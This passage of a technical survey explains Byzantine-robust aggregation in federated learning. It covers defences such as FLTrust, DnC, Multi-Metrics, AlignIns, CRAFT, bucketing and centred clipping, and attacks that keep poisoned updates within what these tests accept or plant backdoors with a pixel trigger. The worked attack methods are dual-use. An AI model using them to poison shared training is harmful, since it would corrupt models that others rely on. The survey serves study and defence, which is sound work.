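FLTrust also has a theorem that bounds its error for any number of malicious clients. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, clients that take a single training step per round, and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| is the size of the root dataset. For a million parameters and 100 examples this factor is 100, so the theorem guarantees little for neural networks, and the evidence for FLTrust there comes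 from experiments.

FLTrust also assumes a clean dataset, which may be impossible to obtain, for instance when hospital records can't leave the hospitals. The dataset may also lack the inputs that an attacker targets. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* that FLTrust can't stop backdoors built on rare inputs, since those probably don't appear among a hundred examples.

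A server without clean data could take its reference from earlier rounds. In *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server clusters updates by cosine similarity during the initial rounds and records the mean and variance of the similarity scores in the main cluster. It then accepts only updates whose scores fit those statistics. This method doesn't need clean data, but it assumes that nobody attacks during the initial rounds, and an attacker who joins early can break that assumption.

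### The direction in which updates differ most

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, reasoned that malicious clients can only do damage by pulling the average in some direction, and that a strong pull should make the updates vary more in that direction than in any other. Their defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), looks for it as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of the parameters (10,000 in their experiments) and ignores the rest.
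2. It subtracts the mean μ of all the updates from each one.
3. It finds v, the direction of length 1 along which the results vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
4. It gives each client the score sᵢ = ((uᵢ − μ) · v)², the squared distance from the mean along v.
5. It removes the clients with the highest scores, in proportion to f, and averages the others.

The server can repeat the procedure with new random subsets and keep only the clients that pass every time.

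For example, with four honest updates, (3, 4), (4, 3), (4, 4) and (3, 3), and a malicious one, (4, −3), the mean is (3.6, 2.2) and the updates vary most in a nearly vertical direction. The malicious update scores 27.2, and the highest honest score is 3.4.

The accompanying lemma assumes that honest and malicious updates each vary by at most σ in any one direction. If a share a of the clients is malicious, the scores separate the two groups when the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/a. At 20% malicious clients, this condition requires a distance of about 5.5σ, which is small compared with the typical distance of an honest update from the mean, √d·σ. Measuring along a single direction removes most of the noise that Krum's distances add up.

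"Separate" here means that a cut-off exists with less than a share a of each group on the wrong side, so some malicious updates can still get through. Using a random subset of parameters also weakens the test. If the malicious shift is spread evenly over all 2.7 million parameters and the subset contains 10,000 of them, the required gap grows to about 90σ. A shift in a single parameter, like the one that defeated Krum, would usually fall outside the subset. The proof also uses the true direction of greatest variance. The server has to estimate that direction from a few dozen clients, so it probably needs a larger gap in practice.

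DnC assumes that honest updates don't vary strongly in any one direction. On CIFAR-10 with IID data and 20% malicious clients, the worst attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried reduced DnC's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, compared with 36.8 for the best earlier rule. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which every client is a different writer, an attacker who could see the honest updates reduced DnC's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Attackers without that knowledge reduced it by at most 12.7 points.

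### Several measures at once

Huang and colleagues argue that any single measure leaves the attacker something to vary freely. Their defence, Multi-Metrics, takes three numbers from each client's model Wᵢ, where G is the global model:

- the L1 norm of the update, ‖Wᵢ − G‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the parameters
- its ordinary length, ‖Wᵢ − G‖
- the cosine similarity between Wᵢ and G

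For each number, the server adds up how far the client is from every other client, which gives a vector xᵢ with three entries. The score is

δᵢ = √( xᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ xᵢ )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these vectors over all the clients. Multiplying by its inverse, called whitening, puts the three measures on a common scale and avoids counting the same deviation twice when two of them move together. The server keeps a fixed share p of the clients, those with the lowest scores, and averages their updates.

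Huang and colleagues add the L1 norm because, they argue, Euclidean distance becomes meaningless in high dimensions. They cite a theorem that the gap between the farthest and nearest of a set of random points grows like √d for the L1 norm and stays constant for the L2 norm. The theorem is correct, but L1 distances also grow √d times faster than L2 distances, so both gaps shrink at the same rate relative to the distances. Whitening cancels differences of scale anyway.

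A better reason to use the L1 norm is that it also depends on how an update is spread across parameters. The updates (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have Euclidean length 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7 because the second spreads its change over more parameters. An attacker who keeps the length normal may still spread the change abnormally.

The ablation results fit this. Against an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, whose attacker held its updates within a set length, these were the attack success rates:

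| Measures used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L1 norm only | 64.8% |
| Length only | 54.1% |
| Cosine similarity only | 66.8% |
| L1 norm and cosine similarity | 6.6% |
| All three | 3.1% |
| All three, scaled by their maximum instead of whitened | 62.2% |

FLAME allowed 5.1% in the same test, but its main-task accuracy was 81.4% and that of Multi-Metrics 86.9%.

Multi-Metrics assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that a suitable p is known. Choosing p raises the same problem as guessing f.

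### The signs of the largest parameters

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) introduces AlignIns, a defence that measures the direction of updates in two ways. It does not use magnitude to detect backdoors, because updates become shorter as training converges and stealthy attackers match the lengths of honest updates.

One measure is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the current global model. Xu and colleagues found that malicious clients' values tend to be similar to one another and different from those of honest clients. Multi-Metrics instead compares the client's whole model with the global model, which gives values very close to 1 for every client.

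The other test compares signs. For each parameter, the server takes a majority vote among the clients on whether the value should rise or fall. It then picks the k parameters that a client changed most and computes the share of those changes whose signs match the vote. If k = 4, and a client's four largest changes have the signs +, −, +, + where the vote was +, −, −, +, the share is 0.75. The test uses only the largest changes because many parameters in a big network barely move, and their signs are mostly noise.

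The server converts both measures to a score:

(client's value − median of all values) / standard deviation

The defence by Xu and colleagues drops any client whose score is too far from zero on either measure, including clients that agree unusually closely with the majority. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them. FLAME computes this median over all clients, but Xu and colleagues use only the remaining clients, reasoning that these are more likely to be honest. The better choice depends on how reliable the filter is.

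The median in the score resists outliers, but the standard deviation doesn't. Suppose four honest clients have sign agreements of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, and a malicious client has 0.55. The malicious client's score is −2.3. If the attacker adds another client with 0.40, the standard deviation rises and the first malicious client's score moves to −1.2, which might pass.

### Why length and direction need separate tests

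Negating an update, for example changing (4, 3) to (−4, −3), makes it undo what the client learned. Its length stays the same, both over the whole model and in each layer, so no magnitude test can detect the change. Multi-Metrics can also miss it, because negating an update that is perpendicular to the global model changes none of the three numbers the method uses.

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) therefore runs two tests and requires an update to pass both. It is for networks without a central server, where small committees of participants check one another, but a server could run the same tests.

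To test magnitude, a committee member computes the length of the update to each weight matrix and divides it by the median length for that matrix among the other updates it holds. A matrix counts as suspicious if this ratio is above an upper limit or below a lower one, and the update fails if enough matrices are suspicious. Abed and colleagues require more than one suspicious matrix because an honest participant with unusual data typically deviates in only one, while poisoning affects several. The lower limit catches participants that send near-zero updates to avoid training.

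To test direction, the member computes the cosine similarity between the update and the coordinate-wise median of the other updates. The minimum allowed similarity is slightly below zero, so the test accepts an update that is unrelated to the others, as an honest one might be under non-IID data, but rejects one that points against them. For an update of (4, 3) and a median of (3, 4), the similarity is 0.96, and negating the update makes it −0.96.

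In the PoCQ experiments, the tests reduced each update to a model of 1.66 million parameters to just five numbers. The experiments used one dataset, of tissue images, and compared PoCQ only with two blockchain-based detectors, so they don't show how it compares with FLAME or FLTrust.

The committees also assume that most of the small sample each member judges an update against is honest. If 30% of participants are malicious and a member compares an update with five others chosen at random, most of the five will be malicious about 16% of the time. A server that compares all the updates in a round doesn't have this problem.

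PoCQ also makes participants publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each update before anyone reveals their update. An attacker then can't fit its update to the honest ones from the same round. DnC failed on FEMNIST because the attacker knew the honest updates.

### How an update responds to compression

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, measure how much detail an update loses when it is compressed, which none of the other tests measure. Clients often use lossy compression to save bandwidth. The amount of detail lost depends on the pattern of values in the update, and an attack may disturb that pattern even when the update's length and direction look normal.

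In CRAFT, the server decompresses the updates, brings them to a common scale and recompresses them itself, so that clients can't lie about the result. It then records five numbers for each update: the relative error from compression, the cosine similarity between the original and decompressed versions, the mean squared error, the change in the share of near-zero values, and the compression ratio. The server gives less weight to clients whose numbers are further from those of the majority, then takes a weighted median of each parameter.

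Compression can't add information, as Shome and Eiers acknowledge, but it can make some differences easier to see. They prove that the test separates the two groups when the distance between their average footprints exceeds the groups' combined spread, which is close to the definition of separation. With 9 of 25 clients malicious, CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best rule in the others. All of these experiments used IID data and untargeted attacks, so they don't show whether the footprint reveals backdoors.

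### The tests side by side

*Hammer and Anvil* groups defences that remove outliers with those that limit every client's influence, because both work better the further a malicious update lies from the honest ones. However, an honest client with unusual data loses its whole contribution when a defence removes outliers, and only part of it when a defence limits influence.

| Defence | What the server measures | Compared with | Outliers | What the server must know or choose |
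|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Distance to the nearest updates | Other clients | Removed | f |
| Bulyan | The same, then each parameter's value | Other clients | Removed | f |
| FoolsGold | Cosine similarity of summed updates | Other clients, using each one's past | Limited, down to zero weight | Which client is which from round to round |
| FLAME | Cosine distance, then length | Other clients | Removed, then limited | Noise factor λ |
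| Norm bounding | Length | A fixed number | Limited | The bound S |
| Median | Each parameter's value | Other clients | Limited | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | Each parameter's value | Other clients | Extreme values removed | An upper limit on f |
| FLTrust | Cosine similarity and length | A clean reference | Limited, down to zero weight | A small clean dataset |
| GShield | Cosine similarity | Updates from early rounds | Removed | That nobody attacked in those rounds |
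| DnC | Projection on the main direction of variation | Other clients | Removed | f |
| Multi-Metrics | L1 norm, length, cosine similarity to the global model | Other clients | Removed | The share p to keep |
| AlignIns | Cosine similarity to the global model, signs of the largest changes | Other clients | Removed, then limited | k and two cut-offs |
| PoCQ (run by committees) | Length of each weight matrix, cosine similarity to the median update | A small sample of other clients | Removed | Limits for both tests |
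| CRAFT | Response to lossy compression | Other clients | Limited | Compressor settings |

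## Why do honest clients with different data make the tests harder?

Most of the tests in the table compare each client's update with those of other clients, so they work best when honest updates are close together. When clients hold different data, their updates differ even if nobody is attacking.

Suppose five hospitals train a classifier of medical scans, and only the fifth has patients with a certain rare disease. The model has two parameters, and the second helps it recognise that disease. The hospitals send the updates (1.0, 0.1), (1.2, 0.0), (0.8, 0.0), (1.1, −0.1) and (0.5, 3.0). The server uses Multi-Krum with f = 1, so it averages the four updates with the lowest scores. The first four hospitals score between 0.07 and 0.15, and the fifth scores about 17.8. The server drops the fifth update, so the second parameter doesn't change. Plain averaging would have raised it by 0.6.

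The same thing happens in every later round. The other hospitals' updates shrink as the model fits their scans, but the fifth hospital's update stays long because the model still gets the disease wrong. The finished model never recognises the disease and gives those patients a more common diagnosis. If the disease accounts for 1% of scans, overall accuracy falls by about one point, which a server without test data can't detect.

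A looser test wouldn't solve this, because a malicious fifth client could also send (0.5, 3.0). The more the honest updates vary, the further a poisoned one can be from them without looking unusual. Larger training batches don't help much either, because they reduce the noise from the random choice of examples but not the differences between the clients' data.

### Losing accuracy without an attacker

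In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) measured accuracy with 20 clients, none of them malicious, each sending one gradient per round. On IID CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 82.4% with plain averaging, 78.8% with the coordinate-wise median and 67.5% with Krum. When they split the data so unevenly that some clients had no examples of some classes, plain averaging still reached 81.2%, but the median and Krum both fell to 10%, the level of random guessing.

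Attacks also did more damage on non-IID data. Li and colleagues tested a rule that, like FLAME, clips updates to a median length and clusters them by direction. Against five malicious clients that trained the model in reverse, the rule kept 78.0% accuracy on IID data and 24.3% on non-IID data.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found a similar loss of accuracy on MNIST. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients, and made the most common digit about 500 times as frequent as the least common. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the median reached 80.4%. They attribute the gap to models that learned only the two or three most common digits.

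They also designed an attack, mimic, that works only because clients' data differ. All the malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, the one farthest along the direction in which honest updates vary most. The copies are as plausible as the original. A test for near-duplicates, such as FoolsGold, could catch them, but it would also reduce the weight of the honest client whose update was copied.

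Krum is especially vulnerable to the mimic attack. With 20 honest clients and five copying ones, Krum adds up 18 distances for each update, and five of those are zero for the copied update and its copies. Accuracy with Krum was 90.4% on IID data and 37.3% on non-IID data. With plain averaging, which has no defence, accuracy was 92.7% on the non-IID data.

### A floor under the error

Part of this loss is unavoidable. As in the bound on training error for (f, κ)-robust rules, let G² limit the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues call a learning algorithm (f, ε)-Byzantine resilient if, with f malicious clients, it returns a model at which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most ε. If an algorithm achieves this for every set of smooth loss functions that respects the limit G, then

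ε = Ω((f/n) × G²)

The Ω means "at least some constant times". The floor rises with the share of malicious clients and with the square of the differences between honest ones, and longer training doesn't lower it.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved this result using two situations that the server can't tell apart, as in the proof of the lower limit on κ. For example, suppose 100 clients train a model with a single parameter x. The model fits the data of 90 clients best at x = 0, and the other ten send updates that pull towards x = 1.

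- If all 100 clients are honest, the best compromise is x = 0.1.
- If the ten are malicious and only pretend to hold such data, the right answer is x = 0.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must return the same x. Returning x = 0.05 is off by 0.05 in both cases, and any other value is further off in one of them. With a simple quadratic loss, the squared gradient at x = 0.05 is 0.0025. If the ten clients pulled towards x = 2 instead, G would double and the unavoidable squared gradient would quadruple.

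The floor disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data, as a large enough neural network sometimes can. Honest gradients then shrink to zero together, and an attacker stands out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can converge fully in this case if the share of malicious clients is small enough. In their MNIST tests, larger networks reduced the disagreement between clients' gradients, relative to the length of the average gradient.

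In other cases a fixed limit G is too optimistic. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out that such a limit excludes even least-squares regression, and they call lower bounds based on it essentially vacuous. They instead allow the average squared difference to be as large as G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the honest clients' average gradient. The largest share of malicious clients that any algorithm can withstand then falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), which is a third for B = 1. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a tight lower bound on the error under the same condition.

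According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), B² can be as high as 2(L/μ − 1) for bowl-shaped losses, where L/μ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. If that ratio is ten, the tolerable malicious share would be only 5%. This is a worst case. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) studies how the differences between clients change during training instead of treating them as fixed. For regression, it derives a convergence bound that holds with any malicious share below one half.

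### Averaging in small random groups

Krum and the median lose far more accuracy than the floor requires. Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, bucketing, adds a step before the existing rule:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random.
2. It splits them into groups of s, usually two, and averages each group.
3. It runs Krum, the median or another rule on the group averages.

Averages over groups of s clients differ less than the original updates. If two honest updates are typically at squared distance ρ², the averages of two honest groups are at about ρ²/s. But one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of corrupted averages can be s times the share of malicious clients.

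Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable s, the output's expected squared distance from the honest average is at most a constant times ρ² times the share of clients that are malicious. This holds for Krum when fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, and for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, when fewer than half are.

The lower limit for Krum reflects a gap that Karimireddy and colleagues found in Blanchard and colleagues' original analysis. That analysis took a bound for a client chosen in advance and applied it to the client Krum selects, but Krum's choice depends on the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof avoids this step, as does the later κ bound for Krum, which holds for any set of vectors.

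These are their accuracies on the non-IID MNIST data, in percent, with groups of two:

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Bucketing helped every robust rule, but Krum remained far behind under the mimic attack. Bucketing also lowers the share of attackers a rule can tolerate. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that with groups of two, a rule that withstands up to 50% malicious inputs withstands only 25% malicious clients in the worst case, when every malicious client lands in a different group.

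That worst case is common in small systems. When 17 clients, four of them malicious, are split into nine groups, the four malicious clients all land in different groups in about two thirds of rounds. Four of Krum's nine inputs are then malicious, and it can tolerate at most three.

### Averaging with the nearest neighbours

Nearest neighbour mixing, the step from *Fixing by Mixing* that tightened Krum's κ bound, also averages updates before the existing rule runs. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, rather than averaging random groups. Krum still selects a single vector, but that vector now combines the updates of most clients.

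Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing followed by any standard robust rule reduces the error to the order of (f/n) × G², which matches the floor up to a constant, plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. The guarantee holds for every run when clients use their full datasets, whereas bucketing achieves it only on average over the random groupings.

They compared the two remedies on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. Without an attack, training reached 98.0%. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, under the worst of five attacks:

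| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so they slightly overstate how well every method performs. Even so, the best combination lost 19 points. Bucketing did better than mixing against some individual attacks. With the geometric median, it reached 91.3% against clients that reversed their updates, compared with 86.3% for mixing.

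Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with n², as it does for Krum. The server also has to guess f. Mixing improves the proved bound only when up to about a tenth of the clients are malicious, but it helped in this experiment, where 24% were.

Neither remedy helps the fifth hospital. Mixing with f = 1 turns each of the first four updates into (1.025, 0), and Krum then picks that vector. Bucketing might average the fifth hospital's update with the first to give (0.75, 1.55), but the median over the three groups would still ignore the large second value. The remedies recover honest updates that a rule discards needlessly, but a rule that must withstand one arbitrary client must be able to ignore one client.

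### Small shifts over many rounds

An attacker can also send values that fall within the normal variation among honest clients. Suppose honest clients' values for some parameter scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of the clients are malicious and always send 0.5. In any single round, 0.5 is an ordinary value, but the malicious clients lower the average by 0.1 each time, and the effect builds up over many rounds.

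Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule can rule out such attacks if it ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. This covers Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean, even when data are IID. The proof again compares two situations:

- All clients are honest, but now and then one of them draws a rare example that gives a very large gradient. Different clients send large values in different rounds.
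- The honest clients never draw such examples, and the same few malicious clients send the large values every time.

A server that ignores which client sent each update receives the same numbers in both cases, although the correct model is different in each. Its error is therefore at least proportional to δσ²/μ, where δ is the malicious share of clients, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ is the curvature of the loss. The proof requires about 32 malicious clients for 1,000 rounds.

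A simple way to use history is worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients:

mᵢ = β × (previous mᵢ) + (1 − β) × (new gradient)

As in FoolsGold's history, the honest noise mostly cancels over the rounds, while a constant shift doesn't. In the example, β = 0.9 reduces the honest standard deviation from 1 to about 0.23, and β = 0.99 reduces it to about 0.07. With the larger β, the shift of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations, which is easy to detect. This works even if the malicious clients don't use momentum, because the honest values are now so close together that there is little room between them.

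Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping. Norm clipping limits the length of an update, but centred clipping limits its distance from the previous round's aggregate v:

v_new = v + the average of (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

Here τ is a radius that the server chooses. The rule shrinks outliers but never discards them, so the fifth hospital keeps some influence. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 1, its update raises the second parameter of the aggregate by about 0.2 in one round. If all five hospitals kept sending the same updates, that parameter would settle at about 0.25, compared with 0.6 for plain averaging and 0 for Multi-Krum. A malicious client that sent the same update as the fifth hospital would have the same influence.

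Without grouping, centred clipping reached 98.8% accuracy on the imbalanced digits in the bucketing experiments, and 91.5% under the mimic attack. Its theorem is weaker, as it covers at most 10% malicious clients and has a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to reduce. The clipping radius τ also matters. In Li and colleagues' tests on IID CIFAR-10 data, accuracy fell to about 10% when malicious clients sent the honest average multiplied by −100, probably because τ was too large for that model.

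Momentum works as a defence only if the same clients are malicious throughout training. If the malicious set could change every round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, whether or not it used history. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Attackers can also exploit momentum. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds a push perpendicular to the honest clients' momentum, which is harder to detect than a push against it.

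Tracking clients' past updates helps less when the data are non-IID. Momentum averages out the noise within each client but not the differences between clients, because an honest client with unusual data also sends a consistent shift. The floor of (f/n) × G² applies even when clients send exact gradients in every round, so a longer record can't lower it. In *ProDiGy* (2025), ten clients, three of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10. Combining mixing with momentum and several local training steps made the defences much more robust on IID data, but neither momentum nor the extra local steps helped consistently on non-IID data.

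## How can a poisoned update stay within what the tests accept?

In the momentum example, malicious clients sent 0.5 where honest values scattered around 1, and no test of a single round could have told them apart. An attacker can do the same to every parameter at once, but it has to work out how wide the honest spread is and which direction within it does the most harm.

### A small shift in every parameter

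Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this into a general attack. Every malicious client sends the same update, which for each parameter is

μ + z × σ

where μ is the honest clients' average for that parameter, σ is their standard deviation, and z is one number that applies to all parameters. The attacker doesn't have to see any honest updates. It trains its own clients normally and estimates μ and σ from the results.

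The largest safe z depends on how many clients the attacker controls. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and the server takes the median of each parameter. If two honest clients send a value above the malicious one, 26 of the 50 values are at or above it, and the median equals the malicious value. Two clients are 4% of 50, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75.

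This calculation slightly overstates how far the attacker can go. Only 26 of the clients are honest, so on average about one of them exceeds 1.75σ, and counting only honest clients gives a z of about 1.43. The difference matters little because, with 24 malicious values above the honest ones, the median still lands among the highest few honest values.

The attack also defeats a trimmed mean that averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. In this example, the trimmed mean averages two values, and the attacker supplies both.

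### Why Krum selects the shifted update

Baruch and colleagues argue informally that the same update also gets past Krum, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose honest updates have independent noise of size σ in each of d parameters.

- Two honest updates each contain their own noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ².
- The malicious update has no noise of its own, only the shift. Its squared distance from an honest update is about dσ² for the honest noise plus z²dσ² for the shift, or (1 + z²)dσ².

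The malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another when 1 + z² is less than 2, that is, when z is below 1. With many parameters, the distances stay very close to these averages. At z = 0.5, a single malicious update's score is about 63% of an honest update's, and Krum selects the update with the lowest score.

At z = 1, the attacker's shift is √d·σ long, the same as the random noise in a typical honest update. The honest noise mostly cancels over clients and rounds, but the shift doesn't.

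Identical copies let the attacker move its update further, as they did when it enlarged a single parameter. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, Krum scores each update by its distance to its 37 nearest neighbours, and 11 of a malicious update's neighbours are copies at distance zero. Krum selects the malicious update as long as 26 × (1 + z²) is below 37 × 2, which means z is below about 1.36. Bulyan's check on each parameter doesn't help, because every parameter looks ordinary.

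None of this contradicts Krum's theorem, which requires the true gradient to be several times longer than √d·σ. A shift of length √d·σ then can't reverse the step. Baruch and colleagues say in the abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* that their attack depends on the variance between honest gradients being high enough. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer asked whether it wasn't a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypothesis. The answer depends on how often real training meets the hypothesis, and Krum's is very demanding.

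### How much damage a small shift does

To measure the effect of the shift by itself, Baruch and colleagues had every client apply it while the server used plain averaging. This gave the following accuracies, in percent:

| Shift z | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

In the attack on CIFAR-10, 20% of clients were malicious and z was 1. Accuracy dropped by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative drops, since the model only reached 59.6% to begin with. A 66% drop from there leaves about 20%, close to the 20.9% in the table for Krum. Accuracy this low would be expected if Krum picked a malicious update in almost every round.

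Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2σ, while the filters concentrated it. Bulyan, for instance, selects 27 updates from 51 clients, and 12 of those 27 can be malicious. The server still can't fall back on averaging, because the attacker could have one of its clients send an enormous update in case the server does.

On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients out of 51, Krum still selected the malicious update at z = 1.5, above the calculated limit of 1.36. Honest updates evidently don't scatter as evenly as the calculation assumes.

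### Maximising the damage the rule lets through

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* raises every parameter, whether or not that harms the model. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) instead treats the attack as an optimisation problem. For each parameter, the attacker finds out whether the parameter's global value would rise or fall without an attack. The attacker then looks for updates that push the server's output as far as possible the other way, given the server's aggregation rule.

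To attack Krum, all the malicious clients send nearly the same model. It is the current global model with every parameter shifted by λ, opposite to the direction in which the honest updates would move it. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum selects the poisoned model. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the poisoned model has 19 close copies, so it has to be near only 59 of the 80 honest models.

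The attack on the trimmed mean works even though the server discards every malicious value. Suppose honest clients would lower some parameter. The 20 malicious clients all send values slightly above the highest honest one. The server drops the 20 highest values, which are the malicious ones, and the 20 lowest, which are all honest. It then averages the upper 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed, the result is about 0.42 standard deviations too high. The same attack raises the median by about 0.32 standard deviations. These errors stay within the bounds that Yin and colleagues proved, but the attacker can repeat them in every parameter and every round.

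Fang and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and moderately non-IID data, averaging 50 runs. These are the error rates of neural networks without an attack and with an attacker who could see the honest models, in percent:

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CH-MNIST (tissue images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 → 77 | 16 → 91 | 29 → 81 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 → 23 | 10 → 28 | 17 → 69 |
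| Median | 6 → 32 | 9 → 29 | 17 → 63 |

In a control experiment, malicious clients drew each parameter at random from the spread of the clients' normal values. On MNIST, the error rates were 10%, 7% and 6%, almost the same as without an attack. So staying within that spread is harmless by itself, and the damage comes from all the malicious clients pushing in one well-chosen direction.

### No farther away than honest clients are from each other

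Fang and colleagues' attacker has to know the server's rule, or at least assume one. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for an attacker who doesn't. Both start from the average of the honest updates and move away from it in a harmful direction, and they differ in where they stop:

- Min-Max stops when the poisoned update's distance from the farthest honest update equals the largest distance between any two honest updates.
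- Min-Sum stops when the sum of its squared distances from all the honest updates equals the largest such sum for any honest update.

The four honest updates in the Krum example are (1.0, 1.0), (1.2, 0.9), (0.8, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.2), and the largest distance between any two is 0.45. Min-Max can shift its update 0.28 from the average, in the direction opposite to the average, and so sends about (0.83, 0.85). Min-Sum can shift its update only 0.23. Both shifts are small compared with the average's length of 1.47, but this example has only two parameters. When the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, both limits allow a shift of about √d·σ, which is the z < 1 condition again.

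The two limits differ when some honest updates lie much further from the rest than others do. The Min-Max limit is the distance between the two honest updates that are furthest apart, so one honest client with unusual data lets the attacker's update deviate further. Min-Sum keeps the poisoned update closer to the centre, so it is better at getting past rules that also sum distances, such as Krum and Bulyan.

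Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also built attacks tailored to each rule, which search for the largest shift that the rule accepts. They compared all of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the attacker could see the honest updates. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost to each attack.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to the rule |
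|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack reduced accuracy under Krum to 9.9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes, and was nearly as effective with only 5% of clients malicious. Bulyan, which was designed to fix Krum, lost more accuracy than any other rule when the attacker didn't know which rule the server used.

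The damage a poisoned update does depends on its direction as well as its distance from the honest updates. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, shifting each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation across honest updates lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while moving directly against the average update lowered it by 14.2. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, moving against the average worked best. An attacker can find the best direction in advance by simulating a small federation with its own clients, since the direction that did best in simulation also did best in the real training runs.

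### Why a backdoor needs less room

When an untargeted attack spoils the model's ordinary predictions, the honest clients' training corrects part of the damage in the next round. A backdoor changes the model's predictions only on inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, so their training does little to counteract it.

A one-layer classifier of handwritten digits shows this most clearly. Suppose that the trigger is a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in a corner. Those pixels are black in ordinary images, with a value of 0, and the gradient of a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. Honest clients therefore never change the 25 weights that connect the square to the class "0". An attacker who raises each of them by 0.4 raises that class's score by 10 on every image with the trigger and leaves ordinary images unaffected. The whole change has a length of only √25 × 0.4 = 2, and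 the attacker can spread it over as many rounds as it likes. (A median of each parameter would undo this particular change, because all the honest clients send zero for those weights. A test of length or distance would miss it.)

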